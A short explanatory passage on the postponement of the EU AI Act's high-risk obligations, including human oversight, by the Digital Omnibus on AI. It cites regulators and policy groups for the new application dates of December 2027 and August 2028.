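These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is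 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

AI companies could not have delayed these duties by themselves, because the delay needed approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. But the people the duties would have protected had no veto over it. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.
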